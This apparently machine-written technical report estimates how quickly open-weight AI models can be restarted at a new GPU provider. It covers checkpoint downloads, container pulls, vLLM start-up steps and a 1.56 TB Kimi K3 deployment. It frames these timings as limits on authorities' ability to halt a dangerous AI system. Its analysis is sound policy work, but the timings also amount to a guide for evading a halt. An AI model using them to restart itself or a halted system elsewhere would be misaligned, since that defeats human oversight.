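# How quickly AI inference workloads can move to another GPU provider

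## What has to move, and how redeployment time adds up

An inference workload is a trained AI model answering requests on GPUs (graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computing for AI), together with the software around it. The operator often rents the GPUs from a GPU provider, which can be anything from one of the largest clouds to a small specialist firm or a marketplace. Some models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model. If one provider stops running such a model, an engineer can estimate fairly well from file sizes and network speeds how long it will take to download and start it elsewhere. The rest of the delay can't be looked up on a specification sheet, because it depends on whether GPUs are free and how fast people act.

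How quickly inference can move matters for emergency halts of AI systems. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues that authorities may need to shut down a dangerous system rapidly, and that this is fairly simple if the system stays inside data centres. Open weights make it harder. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run, and that the weights of the top open models come to about 1 TB, which is easy to copy. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that if the server running an AI agent's program is shut down, the operator can start the program again elsewhere, and that no AI-governance instrument in force covers the servers or the chips. However, *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that running an open-weight model at scale still takes specialised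 hardware, which mostly sits in centralised clusters and costs more than most actors can pay. A large service is therefore much easier to keep shut down than a single copy.

### The parts of an inference workload

The checkpoint, the set of files that hold the model's weights (its trained parameters), is usually by far the largest part of what has to move. Its size is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. For example, a model with 1.8 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 3.6 GB (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026, *Breaking the Ice*). *ServerlessLLM* (Fu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) puts LLaMA-2-70B at 130 GB and Grok-1 at more than 600 GB. The newer Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 TB.

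Operators can fetch open checkpoints from a model hub, a public download site such as Hugging Face or ModelScope. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* counts over 3 million models on its site. For a move, this means the weights do not have to come from the old provider at all. The old machines can go dark without warning and the new ones can still download the same files. (A company that has altered a model privately does need its own copy somewhere else.)

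The checkpoint needs a serving engine, such as the widely used vLLM or SGLang, to load it onto GPUs and answer requests. An engine depends on specific versions of many other pieces of software, so engineers package everything in a container image, which runs the same way on different machines. *Using Docker*, in vLLM's documentation, gives a single command that names the official image and a model on Hugging Face and starts a server. There are separate images for AMD and Intel chips. The page lists one build at 6.93 GB, which is small compared with a large checkpoint. The server accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so a client that already uses it may need little more than a new address.

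The remaining parts are the configuration and the network address, and both are text. Many operators write them for Kubernetes, software that starts, places and restarts containers across a cluster of machines according to a written description. In vLLM's *Using Kubernetes*, one description names the image, the model, the number of GPUs, the memory, the storage, the password for the hub and the health checks, and a second, shorter one gives the server its address inside the cluster. Kubernetes then keeps adjusting the cluster to match the descriptions. According to Kubernetes' *Overview*, it replaces containers that fail and sends users to a new container only when it is ready. The same page describes containers as portable across the major public clouds and a company's own hardware. That is broadly right, although the description may need edits. For example, the line that requests an Nvidia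 GPU differs from the line for an AMD GPU.

The customer also has to rent machines. Providers usually rent out large GPUs by the node, a single server that usually has eight of them. On-demand capacity is rented by the hour or less. At AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the customer pays by the hour or second, with a 60-second minimum and no long-term commitment, and decides when to start a machine and when to give it up, according to *Amazon EC2 On-Demand Pricing*. Spot capacity is cheaper, but the provider can take it back at any time. Reserved capacity is booked ahead under contract. None of this guarantees that a machine is available, and providers also set a quota on how many GPUs each account may rent.

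### Why inference moves more easily than training

Inference reads a model's weights but, unlike training, doesn't change them. A replica is one complete running copy of a model, on one or more GPUs. After a month of service its weights still match the files on the hub, so nothing has to be copied from the old machine's GPUs.

The memory of conversations in progress does change during inference. A language model handles text in tokens, pieces about the size of a word or smaller. It processes the whole prompt at once (the prefill phase) and then writes its answer one token at a time (the decoding phase), with each new token depending on all the earlier ones. To avoid reprocessing the earlier tokens, the engine stores two sets of intermediate results for each one, the keys and the values, in a reserved area of GPU memory called the KV cache. *Efficient KV Cache Migration for Geo-Distributed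 LLM Inference in Collaborative Edge Computing* (2026) describes this cache as crucial to fast inference. Noor, Rafee and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in Cloud*, write that it takes up tens of gigabytes per session for long conversations and documents, and they call today's serving engines "intensely stateful" for that reason.

The KV cache matters much less for a move than for a running engine, because a new machine that has the weights and the text of the conversation can rebuild it by running the prefill phase again. Fu and colleagues built a system that moves a half-finished answer between servers this way. It sends only the tokens and recomputes the cache at the destination, which the user sees as a pause. At four bytes per token, a conversation of 100,000 tokens is 400 KB.

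Inference is therefore nearly stateless, as long as the text of the conversation survives. It survives if the user's own program stores it and sends it with each request. If the only copy was on the old provider's disks, it may be lost.

Inference services are also easier to move than large training runs because they can be moved in small pieces. *SkyServe* (Mao, Xia and colleagues, 2024) describes a service as a set of replicas that answer requests independently, with little traffic between them. An operator can therefore start replicas at different times and with different providers. To move a large training run, an operator has to find thousands of GPUs that can work together, and also has to transfer the run's latest weights, which are not on any public hub.

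Training is in one respect easier to move than inference. Mao and colleagues point out that a training job that loses its machines can resume later from a saved checkpoint, since it only has to finish by a deadline. An hour without machines delays a training job by an hour, but it takes an inference service offline for its users.

### The time budget

Redeployment time is the time from the decision to move until the model answers its first request at the new provider. It adds up like this:

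redeployment time = account + search for GPUs + machine start + the longer of (image download, weight download) + engine start + redirection of users

Any step the operator has completed in advance counts as zero. In this example, the operator already has an account and GPUs waiting. Downloading a 100 GB checkpoint at 0.5 GB per second takes 100 / 0.5 = 200 seconds, and downloading a 7 GB image at the same speed takes 14 seconds. If both downloads run in parallel at full speed, only the 200 seconds count. If they share one connection, the combined 107 GB takes 214 seconds. The figures below for machine start, engine start and redirection are round numbers for illustration.

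| Term | What it covers | What decides it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Sign-up, identity and payment checks, quota | People at the provider | 0 (done before) |
| Search for GPUs | From the first request for machines until a provider grants them | The market | 0 (done before) |
| Machine start | From the grant until the machine accepts commands | The provider's systems; measurable | 120 s |
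| Image download | Fetching the container image | Computed: size / speed | 14 s, hidden behind the weights |
| Weight download | Fetching the checkpoint | Computed: size / speed | 200 s |
| Engine start | From launching the engine until it can answer | Model, software and processor; measurable | 90 s |
| Redirection | Pointing users to the new address | The operator's set-up | 60 s |

The total is 470 seconds, a little under eight minutes. A network of 5 GB per second cuts the weight download to 20 seconds and the total to 290. If the search is included and takes six hours, the faster network still saves three minutes, but the saving hardly matters. The same is true if an account check has to wait for someone to return on Monday. In an unprepared move, the computed terms may matter least, even though engineers work hardest to shorten them.

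Engine start deserves a closer look, because part of it is easy to miss. Kabakibo and colleagues timed vLLM on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU, and found six steps:

1. starting the program and its libraries
2. loading the tokenizer, which turns text into tokens
3. loading the weights onto the GPU
4. compiling the model into faster code
5. measuring how much memory is left for the KV cache
6. recording the sequence of GPU operations so that the engine can replay it

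For a model with 3 billion parameters, this took about 20 seconds in total. Most of that time was spent on CPU work, and using a different GPU changed the total little.

Two of the test conditions make moving to a new provider look faster than it normally would be. The weights were already in the server's main memory, and the engine could reuse compiled code from an earlier run. Loading that code took 3 to 6 seconds, but the step took 11 to 21 seconds with the cache of compiled code disabled. A cold start, which means starting a replica on a machine that has not run the model before, normally has neither advantage, unless the operator has also copied the compiled code to that machine.

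Larger models take longer to load. Fu and colleagues estimated that LLaMA-2-70B takes at least 26 seconds to download at 5 GB per second, and measured 84 seconds to load it from local disks onto eight GPUs with PyTorch, a standard software library. Their loader was 3.6 to 8.2 times faster than existing ones, so the 84 seconds is far from a physical limit.

The formula is an approximation. It can understate the total in vLLM's simplest Kubernetes set-up, where the engine fetches the weights itself after the container has started, so the image and weight download times add. It can also overstate the total if the weights download during part of the engine start. Schuurman and Kaufman describe a tool that allows this overlap by sending weights from storage straight into GPU memory, in *Accelerate model downloads on GKE with NVIDIA Run:ai Model Streamer*. For a 100 GB model, either error is probably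 a minute or two at most.

### Three end points

"Back up" can mean three different things, and sources often mix them.

A first reply needs only one replica. vLLM's Kubernetes guide ends at this point, with a test request to the new server. If the operator sends that request directly to the new address, no time is needed to redirect traffic either. The first reply is the relevant end point for a halt order aimed at a model that is dangerous even as a single copy.

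Restoring the old level of service takes as many replicas as before. If a service ran 40 replicas on eight GPUs each, it needs 8 GPUs to send its first reply and 320 to return to the old level, and a provider with 8 free GPUs may well not have 320. Download time changes less, provided the source can supply all the machines at once. If 40 machines each fetch 100 GB at 0.5 GB per second, the source must deliver 20 GB per second. Clouds sell storage caches for this situation, and Schuurman and Kaufman describe one at Google that can deliver up to 2.5 TB per second. The time to restore the old level of service therefore depends mostly on how long it takes to find enough GPUs.

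Besides the model, a complete product includes customer accounts, stored conversations, billing, search indexes, logs and alarms. Kubernetes supplies no databases and prescribes no logging or monitoring system, so moving the Kubernetes description to a new provider does not move these. Someone has to copy their data or restore it from a backup, then check that nothing is missing. The time budget above does not include that work.

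Published start-up times also cover different steps. Kabakibo and colleagues measure from the launch of the engine until vLLM prints "Application startup complete", which excludes time spent on the machine, the image and the network. Mao and colleagues report 183 seconds for a model of about 7 billion parameters on AWS. That includes starting the machine, but not finding a free GPU, and the image was already installed. The ninefold difference between the two figures, 20 and 183 seconds, comes mostly from what they measure rather than from speed.

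## Starting a 67 GiB and a 203 GiB model on a ready Kubernetes cluster

In the easiest kind of move, the operator already has an account at the new provider, free GPUs, a running Kubernetes cluster and a copy of the weights in storage close to the GPUs. Only technical time is left. AWS's *Fast model loading for AI inference on Amazon EKS* gives times for two open-weight models on a p5.48xlarge, a node with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. With default settings, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (67 GiB) took 82 seconds and Llama-4-Scout (203 GiB) took 457. After AWS changed a few settings, they took 65 and 59 seconds. (A GiB is about 7% more than a GB, so the two checkpoints are roughly 72 and 218 GB.)

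These times cover only loading the weights and compiling the model. AWS left out launching the node, pulling the image and capturing CUDA graphs, which is the last step of starting the engine. A new node also has to complete these steps before the model can serve requests.

### Node launch and image pull

Launching a node means booting a machine and then starting the Kubernetes software on it. *Faster nodes, smarter scaling* reports that this takes under 25 seconds for most machine types on AWS's managed Kubernetes service, after engineers cut the average by 13 seconds. That figure isn't specific to GPU machines, which also need Nvidia's drivers. Building the drivers into the machine's boot image avoids having to install them during launch. AWS's *re:Invent 2025* recommends this and sets a target of under two minutes from machine launch to a working model. Two minutes is also how much warning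 AWS gives before it takes back a spot machine.

Next the node pulls the container image. It downloads the image's compressed layers from a registry, a server that stores images, and then unpacks them into files on its disk. This is slow, according to AWS's *Introducing Seekable OCI Parallel Pull mode for Amazon EKS*, because the standard software downloads each layer over a single connection and unpacks the layers one after another, so much of the network bandwidth and most of the processor cores sit idle. Images for serving engines are also very large. AWS's *Reducing container cold start times using SOCI index on DLAMI and DLC* lists one vLLM image at 9.7 GB compressed and 32.7 GB on disk.

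Good measurements of this step exist for three clouds. The Google figure below comes from a blogger, dudeperf3ct, and the Azure figure comes from *Dissecting LLM Container Cold-Start* by robcronin (2026), a Microsoft employee.

| Image | Cloud | Standard pull | Faster method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, 10.8 GB | AWS | 113 s | 45 s (parallel pull) | AWS |
| vLLM, 9.7 GB compressed | AWS | 419 s, including container start | 21 s (lazy loading) | AWS |
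| SGLang, 19.3 GB compressed | AWS | 284 s | 133 s (parallel pull) | AWS |
| vLLM, 28 GB on disk | Google | 236 s | No significant gain (lazy loading) | dudeperf3ct |
| vLLM with an 8B model inside, 14 GB | Azure | 141 s | 130 s (no compression) | robcronin |

The two vLLM images on AWS are about the same size, but one took almost four times as long. A slow disk probably explains most of the difference. The 419-second test used a 125 MB per second disk, and writing 32.7 GB at that speed takes over four minutes.

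Parallel pull downloads pieces of each layer over several connections and unpacks several layers at once. Lazy loading starts the container before most of its files have arrived. The 21 seconds measured for it include only the time until the container started, and vLLM still had to fetch the files it needed and load a model after that. When robcronin tried another lazy-loading tool with vLLM, engine start took more than 900 seconds. I would therefore plan with the parallel-pull figures of 45 to 133 seconds.

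### Process start and engine initialization

Once the container runs, the serving engine starts. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work*, timed each step for six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The team, mostly at the Korean university KAIST, used vLLM inside ServerlessLLM, the system that Fu and colleagues built. Each model ran on one RTX A6000, a workstation GPU. The server had the software and the checkpoint on its local disk but had never run the model. A cold start took 57 to 85 seconds, counted from the request to the first token of the answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the time went as follows:

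| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Process start | 7.5 |
| Engine initialization | 17.2 |
| Weight loading | 6.9 |
| Compilation | 24.4 |
| Memory profiling | 12.6 |
| CUDA graph capture and first token | 5.7 |
| Total | 74.3 |

During process start, vLLM imports large Python libraries, including PyTorch. During engine initialization it launches a second process to control the GPU, and that process imports the same libraries again, which takes almost 6 seconds. It also initializes CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs, and inspects the model's configuration to find out what kind of network to build. The inspection takes about 9 seconds. The rest of process start and engine initialization takes 14 to 15 seconds whether the model has 1 billion parameters or 14 billion.

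These steps run on the CPU, and vLLM spreads them over very few cores. In a study of 22 models, Kabakibo and colleagues at Paderborn University and IBM found that one core was always fully busy during engine startup, and rarely more than two were. A CPU with more cores therefore does little to speed up this part of the start. Switching to a different CPU model made some steps faster and others slower.

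The vLLM version matters more. With the same 6.7-billion-parameter model on an H100, start-up times differed more than fourfold across nine major releases over a year and a half, and halved between versions 0.9 and 0.10. An operator who switches to the newest image during a move may therefore get a different start-up time from the one measured at the old provider. Some improvements don't help on a new machine. For example, version 0.11 cut model inspection from 4.5 seconds to 0.1 by reusing a result saved during the first run, and a new machine has no saved result.

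### Weight loading and streaming

To load a model's weights into GPU memory, vLLM by default downloads the whole checkpoint from storage to a local disk and then reads it back. The GPU has to wait for the download, which in turn has to wait for the disk. Weight streaming instead reads many parts of the checkpoint at once and passes each one to the GPU while others are still arriving.

Microsoft engineers Deshmukh and Sethuraman compared the methods using Phi-4, a 27.4 GiB model, on an A100 GPU. In *Stream Model Weights to NVIDIA GPU (vLLM) from Azure Blob Storage*, they measured 113 seconds to download the weights from Hugging Face and 74 seconds to load them from the local disk. Streaming them over the network from Azure's storage took 10 seconds, about seven times as fast as loading from the local disk, though the comparison somewhat favors streaming because the weights were already in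 Azure.

AWS used the same tool, Run:ai Model Streamer, to read from S3, its storage service. The changes that made such a difference to Llama-4-Scout were all settings:

- **Piece size and number of workers.** A checkpoint usually consists of files of 3 to 5 GiB. The streamer gives each file to one worker, which requests one piece at a time. Cutting the files into smaller pieces therefore only creates more requests that wait for each other. Loading the smaller model took 14.0 seconds with pieces of 256 MiB and 256 workers, and 13.4 seconds with pieces of 4 GiB and 17 workers.
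- **Impatience with slow requests.** About 10% of requests to S3 take two to three times as long as the median, and the model has to wait for the last one. AWS set the streamer to cancel slow requests and try again.
- **One download per node.** When a model is split across several GPUs, each GPU can fetch a different part of the checkpoint. AWS's *Accelerate model loading on Amazon EKS* recommends turning this on for any model that needs more than one.

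With this tuning, weight loading fell from 29 seconds to 12 for the 67 GiB model and from 423 seconds to 25 for the 203 GiB model. Storing the weights on the node's fast local disk first would not have sped up loading on a new node. For a 200 GB model, AWS needed about 25 seconds to fill the disk and another 20 to load from it, compared with 25 seconds to stream the weights directly.

Default settings can slow start-up badly in production. *Booting Fast and Slow* (Sinitambirivoutin, Goubet and Manevich, 2026) describes start-ups of up to 27 minutes for the largest models at H Company, which runs AI agents on its own vLLM replicas. Loading the weights of a 397-billion-parameter model, about 409 GB, took nearly 11 minutes of that, partly because the storage software didn't recognise the machine type and assumed a slow network connection. Reading directly from S3 was even slower at first, at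 892 seconds, because each of the eight GPU processes downloaded the entire checkpoint, 3.2 TB in total. When each process fetched only one eighth, loading took 204 seconds.

That is still only 2 GB per second. AWS loaded Llama-4-Scout at almost 9 GB per second, and at that speed H Company's model would need less than 50 seconds. Both teams used p5.48xlarge machines, so most of the remaining gap is probably due to configuration. Sinitambirivoutin and colleagues say that more tuning should help.

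### Compilation, memory profiling and graph capture

With the weights in place, the model could already run, but slowly. PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, traces the model's mathematical operations and merges groups of them into fewer GPU programs, called kernels, so the GPU accesses its memory less often and the CPU has fewer kernels to launch. According to AWS, this increases throughput by 5 to 30%.

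Compilation time depends mainly on the number and complexity of the layers. In the AWS tests, the 203 GiB model took 34 seconds to compile and the 67 GiB model took 53. Larger models can still take longer, and AWS gives about 80 seconds for a 640 GB model. Some formats take much longer. At H Company, models stored in FP8, which uses one byte per parameter, needed extra kernels from the DeepGEMM library, and compiling them could keep a server from answering for up to 10 minutes.

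The compiler's output is only about 15 MB for a 60 GB model. vLLM saves it to disk for later starts, but on Kubernetes, a container's own files are normally deleted with the container. AWS moved the cache to a disk that remains after the container is deleted, which cut this step from 53 seconds to 4 on the second start on the same node.

vLLM next profiles memory by running the model once on made-up input at the largest batch size to see how much GPU memory is left for the KV cache. This took 12.6 seconds for the 7B model in the KAIST tests, but Kabakibo and colleagues measured less than one second with the compiler turned off. Most of the difference is probably compilation, since some kernels compile only when the model first runs.

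In the last step, CUDA graph capture, vLLM records the kernel launches for one token so that one command can replay them. It makes a separate recording for each of several batch sizes. For a 7B model, recording 3 batch sizes took 0.3 seconds and recording 60 took 1.8 seconds. Only the process that made a recording can replay it, so vLLM repeats this step at every start.

### From a new node to the first answer

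AWS's measurements for weight loading and compilation, in that order, are:

| Model | Default settings | Tuned, new node | Tuned, cached compilation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 67 GiB | 29 + 53 = 82 s | 12 + 53 = 65 s | 12 + 4 = 16 s |
| Llama-4-Scout, 203 GiB | 423 + 34 = 457 s | 25 + 34 = 59 s | 26 + 6 = 32 s |

Rough estimates for the missing steps, based on the other tests, are 25 seconds for the node, 45 to 133 seconds for the image, 25 seconds for process start and engine initialization, and 10 to 20 seconds for profiling and graph capture. Including these steps, either model takes about three to four and a half minutes from launching a node to the first answer with tuned loading. The larger model takes nine to eleven minutes with default settings.

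This estimate combines tests on different machines and may be a little optimistic. robcronin started an 8B model in 317 seconds on an A100 with nothing cached, not counting the node launch. Runpod's *Cut your vLLM cold starts from 5 minutes to 90 seconds* reports a median of 324 seconds for a 32 GB model on two H200 GPUs. Runpod, a GPU provider, measured from the request until a worker picked it up, so its figure can include a wait for free GPUs. That wait can be long. In another Runpod test, four starts of an 8B model with unchanged settings took between 273 and 834 seconds.

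### Why the studies disagree about weights

Kim and colleagues found that loading weights takes 5 to 11% of a cold start, and Kabakibo and colleagues found 7 to 10%. AWS found that it takes 92% for Llama-4-Scout. These results are compatible because loading time is the size of the weights divided by the loading speed, while most of the other work takes about the same time for any model.

Llama-4-Scout on default settings took about 60 times as long to load as Qwen2.5-7B in the KAIST test, because it had 14 times the data and loaded at less than a quarter of the speed. Its 218 GB of weights came from S3 at about 0.5 GB per second, while Qwen's 15 GB came from a local disk at about 2.2 GB per second. The 92% is also a share of only two steps, and it would have been somewhat lower if AWS had counted process start and the other steps.

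AWS attributes the difference to model size. It says that compilation dominates startup time below about 100 GiB, and that weight loading dominates above that because it grows linearly with file size. I don't think size is the main reason. Llama-4-Scout is three times as large as the Qwen model, but with default settings its weights took almost 15 times as long to load. After tuning, they took only twice as long, and loading's share of Llama-4-Scout's startup time fell from 92% to 42%. AWS doesn't isolate the cause, but one possibility is duplicate downloading of the kind H Company found, since Llama-4-Scout was split across four GPUs and the Qwen model across two.

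Large models can also load slowly from storage other than S3. In *InstantInfer*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2026) started a 235-billion-parameter model with vLLM in 236 seconds, of which loading took 162. At two bytes per parameter, the checkpoint is about 470 GB, so vLLM read only about 3 GB per second from storage that could deliver 50. They rewrote the loader to read large blocks instead of one small part of the model at a time, and to overlap disk reads with copies to the GPU, which raised its speed to nearly 80% of the link's.

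A faster loader saves a few seconds for a small model on a good local disk, but the loader is the first thing to fix for a model of several hundred GB.

### Which savings survive a move

The loading settings can move to another provider because they are a few lines of text in the Kubernetes description. They save 17 seconds for the smaller AWS model and almost 400 for the larger. Their best values may differ at the new provider, and they help only if the weights are already in fast storage there. Otherwise the operator first has to fetch the weights from a public hub or another copy.

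A compilation cache is available on new nodes only if the operator copies it there. When AWS loaded the cache onto new nodes before starting the 67 GiB model, the first start took 16 seconds instead of 65. However, a cache works only for the same model on the same type of GPU, split across the same number of GPUs, with the same version of PyTorch. An operator can reuse it when moving between H100s with the same container image, but has to compile again when moving from H100s to cheaper L4s. An operator who expects to move could rent a matching machine for a few minutes, compile there and keep the files.

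In Runpod's test, the improved set-up started the 32 GB model in about 91 seconds using saved compilation files. Without that preparation, the first start with the same settings, before the files existed, took about 284 seconds, not much less than the old set-up's 324. Runpod made only one such first start, so the exact saving is uncertain.

The fastest KAIST times, 11 to 21 seconds, depend even more on the old cluster. Kim and colleagues got them by keeping weights and compiled code in memory that two servers shared, and by starting most of the engine before anyone had chosen a model. They emulated the shared memory with two virtual machines on one computer. A new provider would have none of this ready, but the small files behind part of the gain can be copied there. For Qwen2.5-7B, the compiled code and the saved model inspection total about 34 MB and together cut the cold start by 48%,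 from 73 seconds to about 38.

Images stored on the old provider's nodes don't speed up starts at the new one. H Company puts every image it needs on its GPU nodes in advance, which saves almost two and a half minutes per start, but this requires nodes that are already running. Parallel image pulling is easier to get because it is on by default on some AWS machines.

Some time savings become available again once the first replica is running. H Company copies weights directly from the GPUs of one replica to those of the next, and four GPUs each received 62 GB in about 1.4 seconds. It also shares compiled code between replicas. With all its improvements, a further replica of the 397-billion-parameter model starts up to 12 times as fast as before, and the first replica up to 3 times as fast. If startup previously took 27 minutes, it would now take at best a little over two minutes for a further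 replica and about nine for the first.

An operator who only needs a first reply can also skip compilation and graph capture with vLLM's `--enforce-eager` option, though this makes answers slower. A simpler engine saves even more time. robcronin started the same 8B model in 102 seconds with llama.cpp, a lightweight C++ engine, and an uncompressed image, compared with 311 seconds for vLLM. Once running, llama.cpp took about 1.5 seconds per test request, while vLLM took 0.13 seconds.

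## Downloading and starting the 1.56 TB Kimi K3 on rented servers

AWS ran its tests with the weights already stored close to the GPUs, but an operator who switches providers without preparation starts with empty disks. For the largest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, the download can then take longer than all the steps of engine start combined. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released K3's weights on 27 July 2026, and one day later the GPU provider Hyperstack had the model running on four of its rental nodes. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) contains the commands, log lines and costs.

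### From empty disks to a working server

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only about 104 billion of them for each token. Since the next token may use different ones, all 2.8 trillion have to be in GPU memory. Most take up about four bits each in the MXFP4 format, and the whole checkpoint is 1,560.94 GB in 96 files.

Hyperstack used four nodes with eight H100s each. The 32 GPUs cost $64 an hour at spot prices and $80 on demand. The nodes all had to be in the same location, because only machines in the same location share a private network.

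Each node had a 96 GB system disk, far too small for the model, and a local disk of about 6.3 TB. The engineers first set Docker, which runs the containers, and the Hugging Face download tool to use the larger disk. Then they started downloading SGLang's 13.3 GB container image and the checkpoint at the same time on every node. The checkpoint download took about 32 minutes, averaging 0.81 GB per second and peaking at 1.8 GB per second. Every node downloaded its own full copy, so the cluster downloaded 6.24 TB in total, at about 3.3 GB per second.

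Before starting the engine, the engineers ran a script on each node to check the files on disk against Hugging Face's list. The check takes less than a minute, while a failed start can waste ten. The script looks for each file and adds up the sizes, but it doesn't compare checksums, so it could miss a damaged file.

All four nodes then ran the same start command, apart from each node's own number and address. The log of the first node gives these times:

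| Clock time | Event | Seconds since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 07:39:14 | First line in the log | – |
| 07:39:58 | The 32 GPU processes have found each other | 44 |
| 07:45:16 | Weights are in GPU memory | 318 |
| 07:45:18 | Engine has reserved memory for the KV cache | 2 |
| 07:49:32 | Engine reports that startup is complete | 254 |
| 07:50:15 | Server is ready for requests | 43 |

The total was 11 minutes and 1 second. Loading the weights took 317.5 seconds, just under half of that. Hyperstack attributes the 254 seconds to CUDA graph capture, the last step of engine start. The same step took under two seconds for a 7B model on one GPU.

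The loading time of 317.5 seconds could probably be much shorter. Each node holds a quarter of the model, about 390 GB. If it read only that quarter, its disk delivered about 1.2 GB per second, while AWS loaded Llama-4-Scout over a network at almost 9 GB per second. However, some of the loading time may have been spent on work other than reading.

Hyperstack's cost table allows about 8 minutes for renting and setting up the machines, a step the company did not time. Adding 32 minutes for the download, 1 for the check and 11 for the start brings the total to about 52 minutes and $55.46. The download accounts for $34 of that, and all 32 GPUs were idle while it ran.

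The 52 minutes don't include getting an account approved or finding available GPUs. A provider running a test on its own cloud needs no account check and already knows where 32 H100s are free. The figure also assumes that the operator follows finished instructions and makes no mistakes.

### How fast the server answered

The first request was for the model to identify itself in one sentence. Kimi K3 always reasons before it answers, and 109 of the 135 tokens it generated were reasoning. In Hyperstack's tests, the server averaged 5.8 tokens per second with one request at a time, so a reply of that length takes about 23 seconds. With four requests at once, it produced 14.0 tokens per second in total, or 3.5 for each.

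At 14 tokens per second, the cluster generates about 50,000 tokens an hour for $64, or roughly $1,270 per million tokens. That speed is enough to show that the model works, but the price is very high for a service. The server accepts up to 49 requests at a time, and a fuller load would lower the price per token.

The server also probably could not have handled a prompt that filled Kimi K3's context window of 1,048,576 tokens. It advertised the full window, which Hyperstack counts as a success, but the log shows space in the KV cache for only 140,352 tokens. The published tests used short prompts.

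Much of the slowness arose because Hyperstack split every layer of the model across all 32 GPUs, so the nodes had to exchange results over ordinary Ethernet for every layer of every token. It did this because it believed that Kimi K3 had no approved way to give each node its own set of layers. The GPU provider Lambda has since done so, putting half of the layers on each of two nodes with newer B200 GPUs and a fast InfiniBand network, and got 298 tokens per second in total from 32 simultaneous requests. NVIDIA's deployment guide *Kimi-K3* reports that 32 H200 GPUs give each of four simultaneous users about 40 tokens per second, more than ten times what Hyperstack's users would have got. The comparison is rough because NVIDIA's test reused about 90% of each prompt from the cache.

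The model can therefore give its first reply long before the service is usable, even when all the GPUs are available. If a halt order is meant to stop a single dangerous copy, even 5.8 tokens per second may be too many, because an agent at that speed writes about 500,000 tokens a day.

### NVIDIA's guides allow hours

NVIDIA publishes guides for running large models on Kubernetes with Dynamo, its software for managing serving engines. Their times are much longer than Hyperstack's. NVIDIA warns that downloading Kimi K3 can take several hours if no copy is stored locally, and the command in the guide waits up to four hours for the download to finish. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* gives 1.5 to 3 hours for another large open-weight model, which is about 865 GB. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* covers a later version of that model, with a checkpoint of 832 GiB (about 893 GB).

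| Model | Time for download | Implied speed | Time for first start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, 1.56 TB | Several hours; limit of 4 h | 0.11 GB/s at the limit | Tens of minutes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 865 GB | 1.5–3 h | 0.08–0.16 GB/s | Up to about 90 min |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, 893 GB | Limit of 2 h | 0.12 GB/s at the limit | 15–20 min to load on H200, several hours on GB200 |

The implied speeds are size divided by time. For example, 865 GB in 1.5 hours (5,400 seconds) is 0.16 GB per second. Hyperstack's average speed was five to ten times the speeds in NVIDIA's range for DeepSeek.

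The difference between H200 and GB200 is odd, because the GB200 is newer and faster. Loading 893 GB on H200 in 15 to 20 minutes works out at 0.7 to 1.0 GB per second. On GB200, NVIDIA sets a limit of six hours, and a load that took that long would run at only 0.04 GB per second. The guide doesn't explain the difference. The GPU probably isn't the cause, since even an old one can take in data far faster than that. Slow storage or a poor loader on the test cluster is more plausible, and AWS and H Company both found similar problems that changing a few settings fixed.

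NVIDIA's figures lean towards the slow end because they are meant for clusters it has never seen, and a time limit that is too short would abort a healthy download. Hyperstack's figures come from one run on its own machines, in a guide that also advertises them. Neither set is therefore a fair average, and someone moving to an unfamiliar provider should expect a time between the two. They can find out which is closer by checking how much data has reached the disk after one minute, which would be 48 GB at 0.8 GB per second or 6 GB at 0.1 GB per second.

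### Download times for three checkpoints

The next table shows how long three checkpoints would take to transfer at three speeds. The slowest, 0.1 GB per second, is typical of NVIDIA's guides, and the other two are Hyperstack's average and peak speeds.

| Checkpoint | 0.1 GB/s | 0.8 GB/s | 1.8 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 67 GiB (72 GB) | 12 min | 1.5 min | 40 s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 865 GB | 2 h 24 min | 18 min | 8 min |
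| Kimi K3, 1.56 TB | 4 h 20 min | 33 min | 14 min |

Download speed hardly affects how long it takes to move the smallest model, which downloads in 12 minutes even at 0.1 GB per second. The wait for free GPUs can easily be longer than that. Speed matters much more for Kimi K3. If the other steps take 20 minutes, as in Hyperstack's cost table, the technical part of the move takes 4 hours and 40 minutes at the slow speed, 53 minutes at the middle speed and about 35 minutes at the fast speed.

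### How fast the hub can deliver

A download passes through the hub's delivery network, the provider's internet connection and the machine's disk, and the slowest of them sets the speed.

Hugging Face stores large files in a system called Xet. According to Hugging Face's *Deduplication*, Xet splits each file into chunks of about 64 KB and stores only those it doesn't already have. This saves a lot of time when someone uploads a slightly changed file, but it does little to speed up a move to another provider, because a new machine has none of the chunks and has to download them all.

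*Xet-backed storage benchmarks* measured download speeds on one large AWS server on the US east coast with a 100 Gbit/s network connection. The server downloaded a 100 GB file in 94 seconds, at 1.09 GB per second, and repeat downloads ran at 0.95 to 1.26 GB per second. At 1.09 GB per second, Kimi K3 would take 24 minutes to download. The connection could have carried 12.5 GB per second, so the limit was the hub, the download software or the disk. Software settings may have contributed. In *Using Xet Storage*, Hugging Face says the default settings suit the broadest range of hardware and recommends adjusting them on machines with more bandwidth.

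Tests with small files underestimate how fast a large file will download. In the same benchmark, the first download of a 100 MB file ran at 0.07 GB per second, because the fixed startup time made up most of the transfer. An operator who tests a new provider with a small file could conclude that Kimi K3 will take six hours to download when it would take half an hour.

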